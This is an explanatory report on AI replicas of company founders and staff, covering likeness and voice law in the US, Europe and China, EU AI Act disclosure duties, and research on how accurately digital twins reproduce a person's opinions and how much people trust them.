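GDPR doesn't protect the data of dead people, although member states may make their own rules. A conversational replica of a dead founder could be much more powerful than a scripted speech at one event, because his successors could adjust its instructions and then cite its approval of their strategy, and employees who admired him would find it hard to argue back. A founder who wants to prevent this can make his consent end at his death. If he wants the replica to continue, he can give someone outside the company's management the power to switch it off.

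## What the law of voice and likeness requires

A person who has not validly agreed to a replica may be able to use personality rights to stop it. Most American states treat a person's identity as having commercial value that others may not take. European and Chinese law base these rights on the person's dignity. In both traditions, the right belongs to the person depicted, so people misled by a replica must rely on other laws for protection.

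### The American right of publicity

No federal statute gives Americans a general right in their own likeness, and the states have created such rights piecemeal. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertising posters without her consent. The state legislature responded the next year by banning the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. In 1953 a federal appeals court, in a case about baseball players' photographs on chewing-gum cards, coined the term "right of publicity" for a famous person's financial interest in licensing his picture.

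*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) extended the right to imitated voices. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When her manager declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had permission to use the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture. California's likeness statute didn't help Midler, because it protected only a person's actual voice and the voice in the commercial was someone else's. But the appeals court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful under California's judge-made law. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

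A voice clone imitates a person's voice, as the backing singer did in *Midler*, so a developer that cloned a rival founder's well-known voice for an advertisement would face liability under that ruling. But the ruling protects only distinctive, widely known voices, so it covers almost no engineers.

Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and expressly covers simulations. It also applies outside advertising. A person who makes someone's voice or likeness available to the public can be liable if they know the use is unauthorised. So can a company that distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. That could cover a tool made to imitate Sam Altman, but probably not a general voice generator that some customers misuse.

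In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York considered whether the state's much older law covers AI clones. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that people working for Lovo, which develops synthetic voices, had hired them through an online marketplace for $1,200 and $400. Lehrman said he was told his recordings were only for academic research, and Sage said she was told hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lovo then sold clones of both voices under invented names.

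The judge dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but he let them proceed under New York's likeness and consumer-protection laws and for breach of contract. He read the word "voice" in the likeness law as covering a digital clone. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed the actors' account was true. The ruling is still useful to employees of AI companies, because neither actor was a celebrity and the invented names didn't defeat the claim. If a company sold customers a clone of an employee's voice, she could make a similar argument. She would have more difficulty if only her colleagues heard the clone, because she would have to show that the company was using it for advertising or trade.

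### What the NO FAKES Act would add

A bill before Congress would replace some of this patchwork with a national right. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in May 2026. It is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The provisions described here are from the committee's amended text in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

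The bill defines a "digital replica" as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. It must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not perform, or one that materially alters what the person did. Voice alone is enough, so a cartoon founder with a cloned voice could qualify. The definition does not cover a text-only chatbot, even one that closely imitates the founder's opinions and phrasing.

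Every individual would have the right to authorise replicas of himself. He could license that right but not sell it while alive, and the committee added that creditors couldn't take it from him in a bankruptcy. For a living adult, a licence would have to meet three requirements:

- It is in writing and the individual has signed it himself. The original bill also accepted the signature of an authorised representative, but the committee removed that option for the living.
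- It contains a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- It lasts no more than ten years.

The bill's ten-year limit would shorten a perpetual licence like the one xAI asked its tutors to sign, at least for uses that count as replicas. It wouldn't help those tutors, because the bill applies only to licences signed after it becomes law. The bill also gives no right to withdraw early, so an engineer who signed at 25 could be bound until she was 35 unless her contract let her out. A union agreement that deals with digital replicas could set different terms.

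Even after the licence expired, a company could keep using authorised recordings, as long as it followed the licence's terms. That makes sense for a finished film. For a replica that answers questions, the clause most naturally means that the company may keep showing old clips but needs a new licence to generate new answers. A company might argue otherwise, since the clause also mentions transmissions.

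After a person's death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they kept using the likeness publicly. A company that wanted to simulate its dead founder to the public would then need a licence the founder had granted or the heirs' permission.

The bill leaves a large gap in its protection of employees. Liability depends on displaying or communicating the replica publicly, or otherwise making it available to the public. A replica of an engineer that answers six colleagues on an internal chat system is probably outside the bill, even if she never agreed to it. The bill doesn't define "public", so it is harder to say whether a channel open to Meta's tens of thousands of employees would count. California's and New York's rules on replica contracts are therefore more useful to her inside the company than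 the federal right would be.

### Satire, platforms and state law

People can use a right to control their likeness to silence critics, so the bill exempts several uses of replicas: news reports about the replica or its subject, documentaries and biographical works that don't pass as authentic recordings, "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", and fleeting uses. None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

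Alexandr Wang's Instagram video of Altman in a furry suit is a good test case. Wang could call it parody. Altman could reply that it used his face to promote a rival's product and that the joke had little to do with him. The exclusion for advertisements wouldn't settle the dispute, because it covers advertisements for works such as documentaries and satires, and Muse is a software product. If Altman won, the standard award for the video would be $5,000 against Wang or $25,000 against Meta, unless Altman could prove larger losses or profits. Those sums would be trivial for Meta, but a court could also order it to take the video down and add punitive damages if it had acted knowingly.

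The missing AI notice on the video would make no difference to Altman's claim. Under the bill, a defendant can't escape liability by showing that he disclosed the use of AI or admitted that the replica was unauthorised. This follows from treating likeness as property, since disclosing that you used someone's property doesn't give you permission to use it.

The bill would require platforms to remove a replica once the depicted person sent a proper notice, or lose their protection from liability. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to block later copies that matched the "digital fingerprint" of the removed file. Matching works for a video clip, which is the same each time someone posts it, but a conversational replica generates new speech in every exchange, so there is no fixed file to match. The depicted person would do better to complain about the service itself, because the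 bill also covers products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. It would not cover a general-purpose model on that ground unless the model's maker marketed it for making such replicas.

In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Joe Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that this system would suppress lawful speech and reports that the foundation joined a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill. His concern is reasonable, because a founder's lawyer could get a mock interview removed with a signed notice and a statement of good faith. To get it back, the satirist would have to sign a reply in front of a notary and give up his anonymity. The platform would then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, and could choose not to restore it. The bill does set a penalty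 of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, and it treats a failure to consider the exclusions in good faith as knowing falsehood. But the satirist would have to find a lawyer to benefit from that penalty, and by then the video would usually no longer be timely.

The bill would displace state likeness claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", except those based on state law that existed on 2 January 2025. *Midler*, the ELVIS Act and New York's old statute would survive. The California and New York contract laws, which began to apply one day before the cut-off, probably would too. States would have much less freedom to pass new likeness laws for films, songs and videos, though they could still legislate on sexual and election-related replicas. An internal help system that speaks as an engineer isn't obviously an expressive work, so states may still be able to protect the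 engineer.

### The bill in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt nonetheless raised free-speech concerns, while the Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms.

On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump posts. Coons answered that the bill was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

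Cruz's objection prevented quick passage of the bill, but the Senate could still debate and vote on it in the ordinary way. It had not become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Until it becomes law, an American founder or engineer has only state law to rely on.

### Rights that rest on dignity

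German courts derive a general right of personality from the constitution's protection of human dignity and free development. This right can protect people against words falsely attributed to them, as well as against copying of their voice or likeness. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine printed an invented interview with her about her private life. The magazine attributed made-up statements to her without copying her voice or face, and an unauthorised text replica may do something close to this.

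The same right covers voice clones. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos. Europeans can also use data-protection law, which covers a person's messages as well as recordings of her.

Denmark's government proposed a more specific right in 2025 and planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. Its draft would amend the copyright act so that people could object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Like the American bill, the draft covers only appearance and voice, so it would not apply to an imitation of a founder's prose.

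China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a book on personality rights. It forbids people to infringe someone's portrait rights by forging images with information technology, and applies the rules on portraits to voices as far as they fit. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor whose audiobook recordings were used to train a synthetic voice. The company that commissioned the audiobooks owned the recordings, but the court held that this didn't entitle it to let others clone her voice. The ruling is relevant to AI companies because they own many recordings of their staff.

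An earlier case in the same court involved a product more like a replica that chats. A smartphone app let users create an AI companion, choose its name and picture, and teach it how to reply. Many users based their companions on the same public figure. The company argued that its users had supplied the material, but the court held it responsible because it had designed the feature and encouraged them to use it. The court found that the company had violated the public figure's rights to his name and portrait, and his more general interest in dignity and freedom.

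### Notices to the audience

China also regulates disclosure to the audience. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require a prominent label on services that could confuse the public, including chat and writing services that simulate a real human in text. Providers that offer face or voice editing must also prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. More detailed labelling rules followed in September 2025.

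In the European Union the corresponding duties are in Article 50 of the AI Act. They have applied since 2 August 2026. A law adopted shortly before, the AI Omnibus, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left most of Article 50 on schedule, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Three of its duties matter for replicas:

| Duty | Who has it | Does it cover text? | Applies from |
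|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | The provider of the system | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic output so that software can detect it | The provider | Yes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally | No, only images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 |

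Older systems had a few extra months to meet the marking requirement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That period ended on 2 December. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that American companies must also comply if their output reaches users in the EU, and that violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood expects companies that don't sign the code to face closer scrutiny.

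A deployer has a separate duty to disclose that AI wrote a text if it publishes the text to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A company could therefore have a replica write an essay on AI policy, get an editor to check it and publish it under the founder's name with no visible notice.

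Article 50 also applies inside companies. If Meta gave its Dublin staff the Zuckerberg replica, it would have to tell them they were talking to an AI, unless the setting made that obvious. Technical output that stays within a defined professional group is exempt, but Ropes & Gray describe the exception as narrow and "strictly" technical, and a founder's views on strategy are not technical output. Neither the right of publicity nor the NO FAKES Act would require Meta to tell its California staff the same thing.

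The notice must come no later than the first interaction or exposure, a less demanding rule than many advocates of labels would like. Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank revealed his clone 30 minutes into an analysts' call, which would have been too late under this rule. But a company that told an employee once, at the start of her first conversation with a replica, could argue that it had done enough, even if she kept using the replica for a year.

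### Four founders on Grok

In September 2026 a user built chatbot versions of Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, from Grok templates. Suppose the bots communicate only in text and use the men's real names without their permission.

In the United States, the four would have a weak case as long as the user was not selling or advertising anything. The likeness laws of New York, California and Tennessee all protect names, but mainly against commercial use. A paid subscription to "Sam Altman" would be riskier, as would an xAI advertisement that used the other three founders' names to attract people to Grok.

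Style is harder to protect than a name, though some courts have interpreted identity broadly. In 1983 a federal appeals court sided with the television host Johnny Carson against a company that rented out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, because the phrase that introduced him every night was enough to identify him. In 1992 another court let the game-show hostess Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig and gown beside a board of letters. A lawyer for Altman might similarly argue that a bot with his habits of speech is recognisably Altman even under another name. But both cases concerned advertising or merchandise, and a free bot that discusses AI looks more like commentary, which the US Constitution strongly protects.

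The four would do better in Germany or China. A German court could ask whether the bot had attributed invented opinions to Amodei that readers would take as real. A Chinese court could start from the use of his name, and the AI companion case suggests it might also hold the platform responsible if the platform had encouraged such bots.

If the user added cloned voices and realistic faces, more of the laws would apply:

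| Law | Text only, under the real name | Realistic voice or face | If the depicted person consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state likeness law | Mostly commercial uses | Commercial uses, and more in Tennessee | No claim |
| NO FAKES Act (a bill) | Not covered | Covered if public, with exceptions such as satire | No claim |
| German personality right | Covered if it attributes false statements | Covered | Usually no claim |
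| Danish proposal | Not covered | Covered if shared publicly | No claim |
| China's Civil Code | Name and dignity | Covered | Usually no claim |
| China's labelling rules | Label | Label | Label still required |
| Article 50 | Notice that it is an AI | Notice, and a deepfake label from professional users | Both still required |

Article 50 would require the provider, probably xAI if the bots ran on its service, to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A page that plainly belonged to Grok might make a further notice unnecessary. Whether the user is a deployer depends on why he built the bots, because the term excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. Net Influencer, a publication about the creator economy, points out that this boundary is unclear for individuals who use someone else's tool. A hobbyist with a million viewers might or might not be a deployer.

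### A founder who consents

The last column of the table matters most for official replicas, because normally only the depicted person, or someone who holds his rights, can bring a likeness claim. When Zuckerberg approves his own replica, he is the only person who could object to it under these laws. An employee whom the replica misleads about her prospects is harmed, but she has no likeness claim because the replica doesn't use her voice or face.

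The American NO FAKES bill would require consent for a replica even if it is labelled, while Article 50 of the European act requires a label even if the person consented. A country that adopted both would still have no rule in either law against a consenting founder's properly labelled replica giving a wrong answer, as Dara Ladjevardian's bot did about the privacy of a chat.

Consumer-protection law covers some of the remaining cases. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use an undisclosed bot to deceive someone online in order to sell goods or services or to influence a vote. An official replica that posed as the founder to close a sale could break that law even if the founder had consented. The law would not cover a replica that posed as him to calm his employees during layoffs, because the replica would be neither selling anything nor seeking votes.

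## How closely a replica matches the person

The harm that a replica's wrong answers can do depends partly on how often it gives them. To find out how often, a company has to check whether the replica says what the person would say separately from whether it sounds like the person, because the two are easy to confuse.

A replica can copy a founder's short, blunt sentences and still reject a proposal that he would have loved. An employee who has read hundreds of his emails will recognise the style, but she can't check the opinion, since she asked the replica to find out what he thought. She is likely to trust the answer because it sounds like him. A clumsy replica would have made her suspicious, so a company that improves only the style may make mistakes harder to catch. Cloning his voice adds to the resemblance without making the answer more accurate.

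Researchers can test a replica's style by asking the person's friends whether they recognise the person in it. They need the person's own answer to the same question to test the substance of what the replica says.

### The Personal Imitation Game

In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players and must work out which one is pretending. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of Illinois, adapted the game to test how well someone can imitate a particular person. Its Personal Imitation Game has three players who know one another. The target chats as himself, the impersonator pretends to be the target, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. The researchers set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and barred personal questions that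 would give the answer away.

In the first run of the game, with people only, interrogators picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is hardly better than guessing. Fooling someone's friends in a short text chat is therefore not a very hard test for a machine to pass.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on ten years of his chats, a total of 434,085 messages, of which he had written about 39%. It also had his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The system retrieved 50 passages from the archive for each reply and did not use fine-tuning. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now obsolete.

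Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues played against the system and learned only afterwards that one player had been an AI. In 10 rounds, the system took the author's place against a friend who was pretending to be him, and interrogators chose the system in 7. In another 20 rounds, the system competed with the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13.

Seven out of ten looks like a win for the machine, but luck could easily explain it. If every interrogator had tossed a coin, there would have been $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely sequences of choices. The number of sequences with at least seven choices for the system is

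$$\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10} = 120+45+10+1 = 176$$

The chance of seven or more is therefore 176/1,024, or about 0.17. The test doubles this to $p = 0.34$, because a result just as lopsided in the friends' favour would have been equally surprising. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05, which would have required the system to win nine rounds out of ten. The same calculation for 13 out of 20 gives $p = 0.26$.

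In the rounds against the author, a result close to chance would be a strong result for the system, since interrogators would choose a perfect imitation half the time. But 20 rounds are too few to establish that the system did this well. The 95% confidence interval for the interrogators' success rate runs from 43% to 82%, so the imitation could be almost perfect, or friends could usually tell it from the author.

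The friends' comments are more useful than the scores. Several thought the system overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting in the same format three times. It also used "let's gooooo" early in a chat, though he tends to save it for the end. One friend who called the other player incompetent got no reaction, and said the real author "would've pushed back". When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been at a bachelor party, the system did not respond to the reference.

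Wellyanto and colleagues admit that their instruction to stay on topic may have discouraged the model from disagreeing. Reluctance to disagree would be a serious fault in a founder's replica, since employees consult a founder partly to hear what is wrong with their ideas. The game also provides little evidence about substance in general. Even a clear win in a conversation about an elephant on a roof wouldn't show that the system could predict the author's judgement on anything he cared about.

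### Friends, strangers and staff

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, ran a larger test at Princeton. They had 114 people hold three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with an AI imitating that person, and 12 people served as the models for the imitations. The best system, a small language model fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to a store of memories, passed as the person in 44% of chats. The best system without fine-tuning, which relied on instructions and examples, passed in 25%. Participants judged the real person to be real in only 71% of chats.

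After fine-tuning on just 500 examples, the small model did about as well as the best unmodified one, and the researchers estimated the computing cost at under $5. Adding the memories seemed to help when people talked about personal matters, such as a favourite holiday, and to hurt slightly in general chat, where the model sometimes brought up remembered details that didn't fit. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

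People who know the person well are harder to fool than strangers. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They asked seven of his friends, and five strangers who had read a short profile of him, to rank his real answers among those of five AI systems. The friends ranked his answers first more often than those of any system, while the strangers preferred one system's answers to his. With one volunteer and 12 judges, this is only a case study, but it is plausible that strangers would prefer a fluent, friendly answer to a real one.

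Guo and colleagues also found that style and substance depended on different techniques. Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, retrieval helped most with opinions and preferences, and systems that combined the two did best. For example, when asked whether he was drawn more to the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The model with fine-tuning alone had picked up a casual manner but gave no opinion. It replied that the question was a tough one and that both had their appeal, then asked what the other person thought.

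Most of Meta's staff are probably closer to the strangers than to the friends, because few have exchanged messages with Mark Zuckerberg, though they may have watched him speak many times. In Shi and colleagues' test, people's ability to spot the imitation depended on how often they texted the person, not on how close they were. Even siblings did badly if they seldom texted. The people best able to spot mistakes in a founder's replica are therefore the few who write to him every day, who also need the replica least. A company testing a replica should ask them to judge it. Ordinary employees may not do much better than chance. Choudhury (2024) found that staff at one firm correctly identified AI answers written in their chief executive's style 59% of the time.

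### Predicting a person's answers

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how closely AI replicas' answers match those of the people they simulate. They started with Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They gave each person's answers to a language model, usually GPT-4.1, and told it to respond as that person. Then 1,784 of these people and their AI twins answered the same questions across 19 new studies, which the researchers had registered in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or accept a hiring algorithm.

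The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own was 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins captured the differences between people perfectly, and 0 would mean that they captured none of them. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the twins account for:

$$r^2 = 0.197^2 \approx 0.039$$

On a typical question, the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. On a separate measure of accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.748. But the same model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person, and answers picked at random scored 0.629. A twin given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746.

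People often give similar answers, so a system can look accurate without knowing much about any of them. Similarly, if a founder rejects 90% of the proposals he sees, a replica that always says no will agree with him 90% of the time but be wrong about every proposal he would have approved.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
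- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer to what the model gave for someone with the same demographics than to the person's own answers.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: the twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, and more favourable to technology.
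- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew facts that the people didn't and made fewer of the usual mistakes in reasoning.

A founder is usually rich and well educated, which should make his replica more accurate. But if people value him for his unusual opinions, a replica that drifts towards the typical answer loses those opinions. The bias towards technology would be particularly hard to notice in a replica of someone who runs an AI company. Employees might hear the replica express more confidence in a product than he has and think it was in character.

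These results don't give an error rate for founders. The participants were members of the public answering surveys, whereas a well-known founder has years of interviews and essays, many of which were probably in the model's training data. A founder's replica may do much better on subjects he has discussed, but that advantage shrinks on new questions. The early model that Strasser and colleagues trained on Daniel Dennett's work contradicted itself even on machine consciousness, which he had written about for decades.

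### Newer models

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed Peng and colleagues' data and three other datasets. For each question they subtracted the average human answer, leaving only each person's difference from it. The language models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of those differences. In Peng and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 did best, at 4.4%, while the newer models they compared, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained 2.2% to 3.4%. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

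People's inconsistency explains only part of this. In one of the datasets, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. A perfect model could have explained that 61%, but the model used explained 5%.

This analysis also makes some better-known results less impressive. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, built an AI agent of each one, and reported an accuracy of 85% on a standard social survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that this score is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's consistency when asked again two weeks later, so 100% would mean that the agent matched the person's answers as well as the person did. Using a different dataset, Ahn and colleagues calculated that predicting the average answer for everyone would score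 about 93% on a scale of this kind, compared with 89% for the language model. A score of 85% may therefore reflect knowledge of people in general more than knowledge of the individual.

Other 2026 results are mixed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which included GPT-5.4, found that a fuller description of each person helped some models and hurt others. But it measured differences between supporters of political parties, not individual answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had older models, including GPT-4, fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users. Giving the models a user's posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and adding more posts didn't steadily reduce the errors. The models did best with people whose personalities were close to average.

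GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting individuals, so a developer shouldn't assume that its model is better at this just because it is better at other things. Companies already have stronger models than these, and one of those models may be much better at predicting individuals.

### Twenty misquotations a day

No developer appears to have published an error rate for a replica of its founder. Suppose it is 2%, which most people would consider good, and that the replica gives 1,000 answers a day. Lenny Rachitsky's chatbot would reach that number if each of its 100 daily conversations contained ten answers. Then

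$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20$$

The founder's own company would misquote him 20 times a day. He would see a newspaper's misquotations in print and demand corrections, but the replica makes its mistakes in private chats with people who have little reason to doubt its answers. An employee who asked it 50 questions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If each of Meta's 79,000 employees asked one question a week, the replica would give about 316 wrong answers every working day.

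The errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 questions concern things the founder has already written about, and the replica gets 1% of them wrong. The other 100 are new, and it gets 11% of those wrong. That makes 20 errors, so the overall rate is still 2%. But people most need the founder for the new questions, because they can look up answers to the others. A company that reports only the overall rate would make the replica seem safer than it is for new questions.

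An error about how much safety testing the founder expects could affect a release, so it matters far more than an error about a button's colour, which wastes an afternoon. The company also has to decide what counts as an error, because the founder's views change. If he changed his mind in February, a replica that accurately reports what he thought in January gives the wrong advice.

### Would private memos lower the rate?

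A founder's private thinking on strategy, which Meta has used for its Zuckerberg replica, would probably make a replica's answers more accurate on questions that the material covers. In Ahn and colleagues' data, a person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the stable, question-specific part of their opinion. The language model, which had much other information about the person but not that answer, captured about 10%. A memo in which a founder explains why he won't open a Paris office is much like an earlier answer, and retrieval can give it to the model when somebody asks about Paris.

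Adding a lot of loosely related text helps much less. Peng and colleagues found that a summary of about 13,000 characters worked roughly as well as a person's full record, which was ten times as long. In Guo and colleagues' study, adding older messages improved the imitation until the archive covered about eight years, after which the match got slightly worse. They measured similarity of wording, so the result applies more to style than to opinions. Old memos may also lead the replica to recommend a strategy the company has since abandoned.

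Fine-tuning on the memos could make the replica less accurate. Ahn and colleagues examined two fine-tuned models, and both were worse than the originals at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from the average. In Peng and colleagues' data, fine-tuning made the twins' answers look more human, because they varied almost as much as real people's, but it did not make the twins more like the people they were copying. Both models were fine-tuned on many people's answers, however, so a model trained on one founder's memos might behave differently.

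Memos also can't settle questions that their author never considered. Suppose a founder has written that his company must win on price, and a rival then halves its prices. He might match the cut or abandon the product, and the memo is consistent with either. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that even when a twin had relevant information, its predictions were more accurate if its reasoning resembled the person's. A memo may reveal little of the founder's reasoning, especially if he wrote it to win an argument and left out his doubts.

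A developer could use its own records to test how closely a replica matches its founder. It could hold back the founder's decisions from the past three months and put the same questions to one replica with the memos and another with only his public statements. It should also test an ordinary assistant that has the memos but doesn't pretend to be him. If the assistant does just as well, the persona adds nothing to accuracy. The founder could answer some of the questions again a month later to show how often his own answers change.

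Such a test would detect a large improvement but probably not a small one. To show reliably that memos had cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, the company would need roughly 2,300 questions for each version if it tested them on separate sets. No founder makes that many recorded decisions in three months. A company that can't measure its error rate that precisely can still limit guessing by having the replica quote the relevant memo with its date, and decline to answer when it finds none. But the replica would then leave unanswered many of the new questions that employees most wanted to ask the founder.

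## Trust in familiar faces and the effect of labels

The damage from a replica's wrong answers depends on how many of them people believe. A company that uses its founder's face and voice hopes people will respond to someone they know, and supporters of labels hope a label will limit that response. Psychologists have tested both ideas, but rarely with executives and almost never with a replica that can hold a conversation.

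### Familiar faces

People tend to like things more after seeing them several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, volunteers rated faces as more pleasant the more often they had seen them. The effect was large ($d = 0.86$, where psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large), and it was strongest for faces with neutral expressions. It disappeared when the volunteers weren't aware of having seen the faces. Laboratory studies of this kind use strangers' faces, and this one measured liking, not trust.

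Trust also seems to rise with familiarity. *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space* found that people rated familiar faces as more trustworthy than unfamiliar ones ($d = 0.91$), which corresponds to roughly four in five raters scoring the familiar faces higher. But there were only 24 raters, and rating a photograph as trustworthy differs greatly from acting on someone's advice.

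Synthetic copies of people can now look and sound convincing, at least briefly. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that knowing a face doesn't protect people from being fooled by an artificial picture of it. In a study described in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, listeners found voice clones as realistic as human recordings. These results don't show that people transfer their trust in the original to a copy they know is artificial.

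### Copies of people the audience knows

In *AI-Generated Virtual Instructors Based on Liked or Admired People Can Improve Motivation*, Pataranutaporn, Leong and colleagues (2022) studied 134 people who watched a lecture based on information from the World Health Organization. In one version, according to MIT Media Lab, an AI-generated instructor resembling Elon Musk, who now runs an AI developer, spoke beside the slides. The other version had the same content without his likeness. An instructor who resembled someone the viewer liked or admired could improve motivation and make people feel better about learning.

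That is direct evidence that a founder's face can affect an audience, but the benefit depended on admiration. Employees who dislike their founder might respond in the opposite way, and a company that has just cut jobs is likely to have both admirers and detractors. Motivation is also different from trust, since a student can enjoy a lecture from a synthetic Musk without believing any more of it.

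A more recent experiment tested whether a familiar voice affects trust and found almost no effect. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave a virtual character the cloned voice of somebody the audience knew. In their first study, 17 students rated their lecturer from memory. They then watched the character speak in the lecturer's cloned voice and in a stranger's cloned voice, and rated it both times. If people transfer their impression of a person to anything that uses that person's voice, the students should have rated the character more like the lecturer when it had the lecturer's voice.

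They did so for likability and agreeableness, but not for competence or any of the other personality traits. The second study repeated the test online with 65 people who followed one of two social media creators. This time the likability and agreeableness effects were gone, and only extraversion moved in the expected direction. Trust did not. The extraversion result may itself be luck. With eight separate outcomes and no correction for testing so many, the chance of at least one false positive is

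$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

if the tests are independent and nothing is going on. Many participants recognised the voice, but they used it mainly to notice what was wrong. They complained about the character's stiff face, and some thought the voice didn't suit the body.

These results suggest that a cloned voice doesn't automatically carry its owner's authority. They are weaker evidence about the Zuckerberg replica, because Meta planned to combine his voice with his own face and mannerisms, which would greatly reduce the mismatch that bothered these viewers. The clips were also short, at 14 seconds in the first study and 43 in the second. Kuch and colleagues think a familiar voice may have more influence when the rest of the character fits it, and they note that close colleagues might react differently from fans.

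### Stand-ins for colleagues

In *Dittos*, Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024) recruited ten groups of coworkers, 39 people in all, at a large technology company. Each group held meetings with two stand-ins for an absent colleague. One, the Ditto, looked and sounded like the colleague, while the other, the Delegate, did not resemble the colleague at all. The Ditto showed promise in making people feel that the colleague was present, evoking trust and helping the group reach decisions.

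The comparison is close to the one needed to judge a founder's replica, because it shows what a likeness adds to an assistant that could do the same job without it. But this was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a human operates the agent behind the scenes, so it tested how people respond to a convincing stand-in without the mistakes a language model would make.

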